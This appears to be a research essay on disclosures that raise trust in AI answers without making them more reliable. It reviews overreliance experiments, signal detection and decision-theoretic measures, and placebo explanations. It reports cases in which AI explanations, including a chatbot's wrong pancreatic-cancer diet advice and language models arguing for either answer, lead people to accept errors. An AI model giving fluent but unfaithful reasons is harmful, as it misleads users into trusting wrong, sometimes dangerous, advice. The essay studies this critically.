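# Performative transparency: when disclosure makes AI systems look more reliable than they are

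## How a disclosure can raise trust without giving grounds for it

Along with answers, AI systems and the companies that make them show users reasons, links, words such as "probably", cautions, test scores and certificates. Each of these is a disclosure, meaning anything shown about an AI system or its output that is meant to help people judge it. Performative transparency is disclosure that appears open but doesn't help its audience judge how reliable the system is. It matters most when the answer is wrong, because the disclosure can then lead people to trust a mistake more.

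Suppose a person with pancreatic cancer asks a chatbot what to eat, and it tells her to avoid fatty food on the grounds that fat will strain the pancreas, which makes the enzymes that digest it. The answer links to a hospital's nutrition page and ends with a caution like ChatGPT's, which *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* quotes as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The advice is wrong, but the patient trusts it more than she would have without the reason, the link and the caution, because they make the answer seem medically informed, researched and honest.

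The scene is invented, but the advice resembles a real case. The Guardian reported that one of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could be really dangerous, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. Google disputed the investigation, saying that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the Overviews link to reputable sources, as Search Engine Journal reported in *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Google has also said that the Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory disputes this in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Part of the company's defence therefore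 rested on links and cautions, which don't show whether the advice about fat was correct.

Explanations and links can make people more confident in their final answer when an AI response is wrong, even if they adopt the wrong answer about as often. The best evidence is an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that 308 American adults were given hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some included links, some both and some neither. Participants adopted wrong answers 78.2% of the time when they had neither and 76.9% of the time when they had both. With both, however, participants' confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.61 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how well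 the response justified itself rose from 2.81 to 5.44. The experiment used general-knowledge questions and did not test the effect of adding a line of caution.

There is less medical evidence on disclosures, and the evidence on whether people can spot bad advice is more mixed. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated AI answers that physicians had labelled as low in accuracy about as highly as answers written by doctors. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from 115 people who judged 15 chatbot scenarios. Depending on the scenario, 11% to 36% of them judged wrong advice to be accurate, compared with 62% to 87% for correct advice, and trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong. Disclaimers had no consistent effect. These results are rough, because the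 two researchers decided which advice counted as accurate without a clinician and did not randomise the scenarios. Still, the deceived patient in the example may well be in the minority.

People can mistake an AI system's caution for honesty. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), one respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so raised confidence in it. Among the study's 52 respondents, the disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. The study shows that this reaction exists but provides little evidence of how common it is.

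### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of another party, and reliance as what a person then does. Either can exist without the other. People act on answers they doubt when they are short of time or have no alternative. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that when people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of whether they trust. For example, an office worker who uses the one tool her employer provides reveals very little about her opinion of it.

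Trust in a system is warranted when the system's actual reliability supports it, which a single answer can't show. A user can get a wrong answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100, or a right answer from one that flips a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, which deals mostly with trust between people, suggests that people may be unable to make themselves trust without any evidence of trustworthiness. If that is right, it helps explain why disclosures raise trust. They look like the missing evidence, and a user in a hurry may not ask for more.

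The main disclosures that may accompany a single answer are an explanation, a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text that a language model generates before answering), a confidence word or percentage, and citations. The same warnings and disclaimers usually appear beside every answer. Developers also publish safety reports and test scores for the system as a whole, and outside bodies issue audits and certificates.

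An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance: the user loses a good answer |
| **AI answer is wrong** | False acceptance; a high rate is overreliance | Correct rejection |

Acceptance of right and wrong answers needs to be counted separately, because a disclosure can improve one and damage the other. Kim and colleagues found that participants who saw neither explanation nor links accepted 67.2% of Theta's right answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones. Participants accepted wrong answers more often because the team kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answer was often the one people would have given unaided. Adding an explanation raised acceptance to 78.2% for right answers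 and 82.8% for wrong ones.

With Theta wrong half the time, the explanations raised the share of correct final answers from 44.5% to 47.7%, but they also led people to accept more wrong answers. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a trivia quiz, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad. For a cancer patient, following harmful diet advice and ignoring sound advice both do harm, but there is no reason to expect the harm to be equal.

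### Why more trust is the wrong aim

O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002 on what people were calling a crisis of trust in British public life. Politicians and campaigners had called for more accountability and transparency. She thought they had the wrong aim, and her argument applies to machines with little change.

We need trust only where we lack proof, so it comes without guarantees and will sometimes go wrong. The amount of trust in a society, taken alone, is therefore neither good nor bad. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, though badly placed trust can be "quite valuable to those in the business of duping others". In her examples, investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, and parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine trusted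 too little. A campaign to raise trust would have helped the parents and hurt the investors. Both groups needed evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand, so that they could tell the trustworthy from the untrustworthy.

O'Neill gave several reasons why openness need not provide grounds for trust. Secrecy is the wrong target, because deception is what destroys trust, and families and patients have long trusted people who did not tell them everything. Publishing information in bulk confuses anyone who cannot sort it. Publication also changes what people write. A head teacher who knows that a reference will become public writes a bland one, and evasive statements replace true ones. When text passes through many hands, readers lose track of who first asserted it. On her account, a specific claim from an identifiable source does help if the reader can check or question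 it. Repeating a claim does not make it more credible, and she remarked that the same is true of reading a story in extra copies of the same newspaper.

One piece of her evidence is weak. She noted that trust seemed to recede in the years when transparency advanced, but she had argued earlier in the same lectures that polls showing a decline in trust mostly record what people say to pollsters. Her point about checking doesn't depend on that evidence, and it applies to the chatbot's diet advice. The patient cannot test the reason about enzymes without knowing some physiology. The line of caution would appear even if the answer were perfect, so it doesn't help her judge this one. Only the link gives the patient something to check, and only if she opens it and reads it against the advice.

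O'Neill was explaining why openness had failed to raise trust, whereas the worry with AI systems is that disclosures succeed in raising it, including where they should not. Both outcomes fail her test, because in neither case do people become better at placing trust.

Research on AI explanations has not always shared O'Neill's aim. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme that established the field, which the American defence research agency DARPA launched in 2016, made users' trust its central objective. They also speak of calibrating that trust, which is close to O'Neill's aim. But a team that measures only whether trust rose cannot tell whether it calibrated trust or just increased it, and an increase is much easier to measure than calibration.

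### Performative transparency and reassurance theatre

A disclosure is performative transparency if its effect is to leave people no better at judging reliability. A forty-page technical report that no customer can follow fits this definition even if it leaves every customer's trust unchanged. Reassurance theatre is disclosure that also raises trust, and raises it equally whether or not the system is reliable. For example, a badge might make people more willing to use good and bad products alike.

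The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how real disclosures fit these definitions. Links without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and cut acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. That makes them an informative disclosure, at least in that study, where the links were genuine and relevant. Explanations without links raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two rises, so those explanations are close to reassurance theatre but not clearly an example of it. Telling such cases apart requires separate measures of how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones (d′), how readily they accept any answer (c) and how much a signal shifts the odds of an error (the likelihood ratio).

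Neither definition mentions intent, whereas O'Neill holds that deception is deliberate, so a passer-by who honestly gives wrong directions deceives nobody. Her rule is right for assigning blame but less useful for finding out whether a disclosure works, because the traveller ends up in the wrong place whether or not the passer-by meant to mislead. O'Neill's own example of medical consent forms illustrates this. Doctors must give patients paperwork that many cannot understand, and then collect a signature. She said the doctors are in all likelihood trustworthy, but the rules require them to "pretend to communicate".

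A sincere designer of AI systems can also give users false reassurance. Some researchers have argued, reasonably, that explanations should help users catch wrong answers, and a designer who believes this adds explanations in good faith. If her users then skim the explanations, find them fluent and accept more errors, she has unintentionally built something close to reassurance theatre. Other designers have commercial incentives to reassure, but users would behave the same way in both cases, and the same test would reveal the problem.

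Regulation can fail in this way too. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined rules that make developers describe their training data. They found a "specification gap" between the goals of many proposals and the disclosures needed to achieve them, and they call for transparency that is "effective rather than merely symbolic". A developer could comply fully with a symbolic rule, hide nothing, and still leave the public unable to judge its system.

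Defining the terms by effect has two drawbacks. "Theatre" sounds like an accusation, but some of the people it describes have done nothing dishonest. Whether a disclosure is performative also depends on the audience. The same audited accounts may be informative to an analyst and performative to a pensioner, so anyone who calls a disclosure performative needs to say for whom.

### When people admit to using AI

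The well-known finding that disclosure lowers trust seems to point the other way. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), with more than 5,000 participants, trust fell each time somebody admitted to having used AI for a piece of work. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the sizes: students' trust dropped 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when they disclosed it. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller drop, but still a drop, among evaluators who liked technology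 and thought AI accurate.

The two findings do not conflict, because people are judging different things. One study examined whether disclosing AI use affects others' trust in the user, according to the journal's summary (OBHDP, 2025). The students are judging the professor, who may have taken a shortcut with work they expected him to do himself. The cancer patient is judging the chatbot's answer by the reason, link and caution that came with it. Students can lose trust in a professor who admits using a model, while the same model's explanations lead the people who consult it to trust it more.

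A fall in trust needs the same scrutiny as a rise. If students trust a professor 16% less for using AI to grade, they may be right or wrong to do so, depending on how well the AI grades. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a small experiment on news writing, is more useful here because it recorded what readers did as well as how they felt. Its 40 participants read articles with no note about AI use, a one-line note or a detailed one. Both notes led readers to check sources more often, but only the detailed one lowered their trust.

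## Measuring whether a disclosure informs or only reassures

Bayes' rule specifies how much a signal, such as a caution or a link, should change a user's mind, and signal detection theory measures what users then do.

### How much a signal should change a user's mind

Before seeing any disclosure, a user faces some odds that the answer is wrong. If the system errs on one answer in ten, the odds of an error are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the odds once the user has seen the signal:

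posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability when the answer is wrong divided by its probability when the answer is right. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and it adds "I'm not sure about this" to 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The ratio is 4, so seeing the phrase raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to about 31%. The phrase is missing from 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, a ratio of two-thirds, so its absence lowers the probability of an error to about 7%.

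A caution that appears under every answer has a ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change a reader's confidence in any particular answer. The same is true of the presence of an explanation when the system explains everything. But if explanations of wrong answers contradict themselves more often than explanations of right ones, a contradiction has a ratio above 1, and a reader who notices it has some evidence that the answer is wrong.

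The likelihood ratio measures how informative a disclosure is, not how users respond to it. They may ignore a phrase with a ratio of 4 or be reassured by a badge with a ratio of 1. A constant warning carries no information about the particular answer, but it might still help users if it prompts them to check. Researchers have to observe users' behaviour to measure these effects.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

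Signal detection theory, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. Here the observer is a user, the evidence is how convincing each answer seems to her, and she accepts any answer that passes her threshold. Right answers seem more convincing than wrong ones on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.

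Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on this scale, in units of their spread. The acceptance threshold, c, is where her cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that she is cautious, and a lower c means that she accepts more readily. Researchers can calculate both from acceptance rates:

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

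c = −½ [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that percentage of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion matters because a difference of ten percentage points means more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.1.

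*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this model to people who receive AI advice, counting accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm.

Suppose a system gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With no disclosure, users accept 60 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. The company then tries two disclosures, A and B, on similar groups of users.

| | No disclosure | Disclosure A | Disclosure B |
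|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 100 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Total accepted, of 200 | 110 | 140 | 110 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.13 | −0.53 | −0.14 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 45% | 46% | 32% |

Disclosure A makes users more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. It raises both acceptance rates by 15 points and lowers the acceptance threshold, c, by 0.40, but barely changes d′, which measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. The answers users accept are no more likely to be right than before. Disclosure B barely changes c and quadruples d′, so users accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

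Real disclosures seldom match A or B exactly. In the trivia experiment with the fictional model Theta, participants who saw neither explanations nor links accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which gives a d′ of −0.33. Explanations alone raised d′ to −0.17 and lowered c from −0.61 to −0.86. Links alone raised d′ to 0.15 and left c nearly unchanged at −0.55. The explanations therefore worked largely like A, and the links more like B. These figures are rough because they are calculated from published averages, which pool people and questions that may have differed a good deal.

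*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is a closer match to B. The researchers added precise descriptions and expressions of doubt to an AI's puzzle moves, aiming them at moves they knew to be wrong. This cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%, and of right moves only from 79% to 74%.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and that anything that only makes people readier to say yes will change c but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the second assumption on language models that had to judge whether AI had written a text. Telling a model that 80% of the texts came from AI, instead of 20%, should shift only its threshold. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough for a proper test, the threshold shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in 3. The separation is therefore approximate,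 and this evidence comes from models, not people. In 24 of the study's 72 comparisons, the threshold didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Users who accept almost everything would cause the same problem.

### Why trust ratings and agreement rates miss the difference

Suppose the company asks its users how much they trust the system. Disclosure A would probably raise the rating. Disclosure B could raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged, because B makes users more willing to accept some answers and less willing to accept others. A single rating of the whole system can't show that difference. Satisfaction ratings have the same defect, since a user can be pleased with an explanation that has misled her.

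Ratings also match behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Participants tended to report lower reliance if they used the underlying evidence in their decisions and higher reliance if they used the AI's explanations. A company that used such ratings to choose its disclosures might well drop the evidence and keep the explanations.

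Counting how often users agree with the system is a worse measure in this example. Total acceptance rises from 110 to 140 with A and stays at 110 with B, so the company would conclude that A works and B does nothing.

The accuracy of users' final decisions can also mislead, because it depends on how often the system is right. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as correct, users make 110 correct decisions with no disclosure, 110 with A and 140 with B. The difference between A and B is this clear only because half the answers are wrong. If the system were right nine times in ten and the acceptance rates stayed the same, users would make 590 correct decisions per 1,000 with no disclosure, 710 with A and 740 with B. A would then seem nearly as good as B, although it gave users almost no help in deciding which answers to accept.

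Accuracy is the measure researchers use most. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. The review had already excluded several studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, so these counts describe the more careful part of the field.

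Even a score with "appropriate reliance" in its name can rise when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice. According to the paper, these results should not be taken to show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

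### When readier acceptance is worth having

A can do more good than harm. With a system that is right nine times in ten, A leads users to accept 135 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per 1,000 answers. This helps users overall as long as accepting a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the system is right only half the time, A leads users to accept equal numbers of extra right and wrong answers, so it helps only when accepting a wrong answer does less harm than rejecting a right one.

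For medical advice, even a system that is right nine times in ten might not be good enough, since following one dangerous instruction could easily do more than nine times as much harm as ignoring a useful one. Disclosure B helps regardless of the system's accuracy or how much harm each kind of error does, because it leads people to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice.

In the favourable case, A is beneficial because the system is accurate, but A gives users no way to judge that accuracy. If a developer attached A to a worse system and users responded the same way, the benefit would become a loss. Users who rely too little on a good system do need a reason to accept more of its answers, but it should be one that a bad system couldn't supply.

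The arithmetic also assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed as accuracy changes, but people may notice errors and adjust. Ibrahim and colleagues say reliance depends on how likely users think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A test on trivia therefore can't show how confident in the model the same users would need to be before following its advice on a cancer diet.

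### Starting from the user's own answer

Acceptance rates leave one ambiguity. When a user accepts a wrong answer, the AI may have talked her into it, or she may have believed it already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by having people answer alone, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. They set aside the cases where the advice merely confirms the first answer and calculate two rates from the rest:

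- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

An ideal user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Reporting only one can make a disclosure look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to give up more of their wrong answers than explanations that highlighted features did (a higher RAIR), but also more of their right answers than no explanation did (a lower RSR).

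Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI's advice was wrong half the time, by design. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it. RSR was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. Across participants, higher trust went with higher RAIR and lower RSR, as one would expect if trust mostly sets the threshold for accepting advice.

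The team concluded that the explanations had not simply made people more compliant, because that would have lowered RSR significantly. The experiment was too small to support that much confidence. The rise in RAIR was barely significant, and the estimate of RSR was so uncertain that RSR could have fallen by as much as RAIR rose.

They also took the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the RAIR is evidence against this. When the only answers are "genuine" and "fake", a person who disagrees with the AI is right whenever the AI is wrong. People without highlighting kept their own answer in 71.9% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and in 70.4% when it was right, so they were mostly sticking to their first answer whether or not the advice was correct.

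If we count switching to the AI's answer as acceptance, the same averages give a d′ of 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it, while c falls from 0.56 to 0.40. On this reading, the explanations had a little of both A's effect and B's, and people were still poor at telling good advice from bad.

RAIR and RSR also record whether the advice changed people's minds, and in which direction. This requires a less natural task, in which people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may then anchor on their first answer and resist advice they would otherwise have taken. Overreliance in ordinary use could therefore be higher than such experiments suggest.

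### Separating the sources of loss

Judging each decision by its outcome can be unfair to the person who made it. Someone who follows a far more accurate AI has decided sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also find, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to a contradiction. People who work with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet in the same experiments most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

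Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker, using whatever score the task awards. Four scores are needed:

- The baseline, R₀, comes from always following the AI or always following the person's own answer, whichever does better overall.
- The benchmark, R, is the best expected score for someone who chooses between the two answers case by case and makes full use of the available information.
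- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did when they disagreed with it.
- The actual score, B, is what the participants achieved.

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that combining person and AI can add. Two kinds of loss follow, each as a share of that gap:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

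Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The example with disclosures A and B shows how this works under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the user's own answer differs from the AI's in all 200 cases and is right exactly when the AI is wrong. Suppose also that each correct decision earns one point and that the ideal decision-maker can tell in every case whether the AI is right. Always following the AI then earns 100 points, and so does always ignoring it. The ideal decision-maker earns 200, so the gap is 100 points.

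With no disclosure, users accept 110 answers and earn 110 points. The best possible score with 110 acceptances is 190 points, from accepting all 100 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Reliance loss is therefore 10% and discrimination loss is 80%, for a total of 90%. With A, discrimination loss falls to 50% but reliance loss rises to 40%, so the total is still 90%. With B, discrimination loss also falls to 50% while reliance loss stays at 10%, which cuts the total by a third, to 60%.

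Discrimination loss decreases under A even though d′ hardly changes, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. Anyone who accepts 140 of these answers will accept at least 40 wrong ones, and those errors count as reliance loss.

The framework's advantage is that researchers can weight mistakes by severity, for example by scoring harmful diet advice as ten times worse than a missed good tip. It can also change their conclusions about what went wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had brought no overall improvement, and the original team suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following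 the AI on the wrong questions. Lowering trust in all the AI's answers would therefore have helped little, whereas a disclosure that identified the weak ones could have helped a lot.

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, comparing a heatmap of influential words with a plain statement of the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar for both, but discrimination loss was smaller when people were told the accuracy. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain little from adding their judgments to the AI's. Guo and colleagues consider such a design poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either does alone.

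They also point out that an ideal decision-maker who has seen both the case and the AI's advice learns nothing more from an explanation derived from the two. This matters for every disclosure of this kind, because it means an explanation can help only by making the information easier for real people to use. A link to an independent source, by contrast, can add new facts.

The framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, and its benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues used an estimate that overstates what an ideal decision-maker could know, then checked their conclusions against a more conservative one. Discrimination loss is also ambiguous, because it can arise when people misjudge the AI or when they misjudge themselves.

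Both this framework and the measures of Schemmer and colleagues require the user's own answer, which a patient who asks a chatbot what to eat may not have. A researcher can still calculate d′ and c using only how often such patients accept advice that doctors know is right and how often they accept advice that doctors know is wrong.

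## Why the mere presence of an explanation raises acceptance

In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, a researcher approached 120 people who were about to use a library's photocopier and asked each one for permission to use it first. Some people heard no reason ("May I use the xerox machine?"), some heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason added no information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

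*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) recounts an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% with a real reason and 93% with an empty one. With 20 pages, the empty reason no longer raised agreement. The usual interpretation is that people grant a small favour out of habit when they hear something that sounds like a reason, but consider the reason itself when the favour will take several minutes. The percentages are rough because the experiment tested three wordings and two request sizes on 120 people, an average of 20 per group.

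Many uses of AI resemble the five-page copier request. Accepting an answer takes no effort at the time, while judging the reason given for it does. The AI equivalent of "because I have to make copies" is a placebo explanation, text that has the form of a reason but contains no information. A developer can attach such text to right and wrong answers alike, so it is equally likely to appear with either (a likelihood ratio of 1) and shouldn't affect whether anyone accepts the answer.

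### A placebo explanation in a diet app

Eiband and colleagues tested whether the mere presence of an explanation raises acceptance. They built a mock-up of a meal-planning app and asked 30 people to use it on behalf of an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilograms and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app would use age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

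The placebo explanation worked about as well as the real ones. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw the placebo and all ten who saw real explanations. Four people in each of the groups that saw a placebo or real explanations chose the salad, while nobody without an explanation chose it.

A study this small can show very little. If explanations made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between zero and four out of ten about 9% of the time. Four people chose the salad in each of the placebo and real explanation groups, which doesn't show that the two kinds of explanation are equally persuasive, because with ten people in a group, the true share who would choose the salad could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The researchers ran no significance tests,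 and all their participants had a background in IT.

The placebo also contained a promise that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than an empty reason did. Choosing the salad was neither right nor wrong, so the experiment can't show whether placebo explanations make people accept more errors.

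Eiband and colleagues suggested comparing real explanations with placebo explanations as well as with no explanation. A researcher who only compares an explanation with no explanation can't tell whether people responded to its content or to the fact that they got one.

### How an explanation can persuade without informing

People may take an explanation as a sign of competence. This is sensible with other people, since someone who can say why a bridge is unsafe has probably looked at it, and someone who is guessing often falters when asked. The habit fails with language models because a model can produce a fluent reason for either answer just as easily, so giving a reason doesn't show that its answer is more than a guess. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, obtained reasons for and against the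 same news headlines by having a model complete "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because".

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* that people see the offer of an explanation as an attempt at transparency and trust the system more for it, whatever the explanation contains. Their experiment gives this idea little support, because explanations did not raise people's ratings of the system's competence and the researchers didn't ask how transparent it seemed.

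People may also mistake fluency for truth, since claims that are easy to take in tend to seem more believable. For example, people believe a false statement more when they meet it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. An explanation of a wrong answer usually repeats the answer in clean prose, alongside some familiar facts that are true. The pancreas does make enzymes that digest fat, and this makes the chatbot's bad advice to the cancer patient easier to believe. Length may also increase acceptance, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

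In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when they have investigated something enough. They need some such signal because nobody can investigate everything thoroughly. They keep looking into a matter while it confuses them and stop once it makes sense. The feeling usually accompanies real understanding, but it can arise without it, and someone who wants to mislead can design a system of ideas to produce it. The deceiver has an advantage over an honest teacher, because he doesn't have to keep his story accurate. One of Nguyen's examples is the conspiracy theory, which connects so many loose facts that believers stop inquiring before they find the flaws.

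If Nguyen is right, explanations do harm by leading people to skip checks they might otherwise make. The cancer patient might have opened the hospital's page if the chatbot had given her the advice without a reason. But the explanation about enzymes made the advice seem to make sense, so she felt no need to look further.

Some evidence suggests that explanations make people feel they understand a system without giving them much real understanding. In the diet-app study, eight of the ten people who saw the placebo explanation felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten who saw real explanations and two of the ten who saw none. In Hunsicker and colleagues' much larger study, explanations raised self-rated understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale but did not help people notice wrong outputs. Nguyen's argument also depends on people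 stopping their checks sooner, which neither study recorded.

These mechanisms could all operate at once, but they predict different results. If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, a clumsy one should raise acceptance nearly as much as a polished one. If fluency matters most, rewriting the same reason in awkward prose should reduce acceptance. If a sense of clarity makes people stop investigating, those who receive explanations should open fewer links and spend less time on the evidence. Researchers can't distinguish these mechanisms by counting only how often people accept answers.

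### Explanations for wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) report three experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, including the law-school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Like Guo and colleagues, they were dissatisfied with studies in which the AI was far better at the task than the participants. In one such study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87% of the time, so the participants would have done best to copy the AI's answers.

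Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, analysed about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the law-school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions right. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases in the reviews and one or two sentences of argument for the law-school questions.

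Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% of the time when highlights explained the AI's answer. These averages combine opposite effects on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, where explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. That result doesn't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

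The law-school explanations are a good guide to how language models now explain their answers. The researchers found no software that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them condensed the correct ones from a preparation book and wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same style. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it sounds, and its faithfulness is how well it describes what produced the output. The researcher wrote these explanations to be plausible, but they had no faithfulness because the AI had chosen its answers without them.

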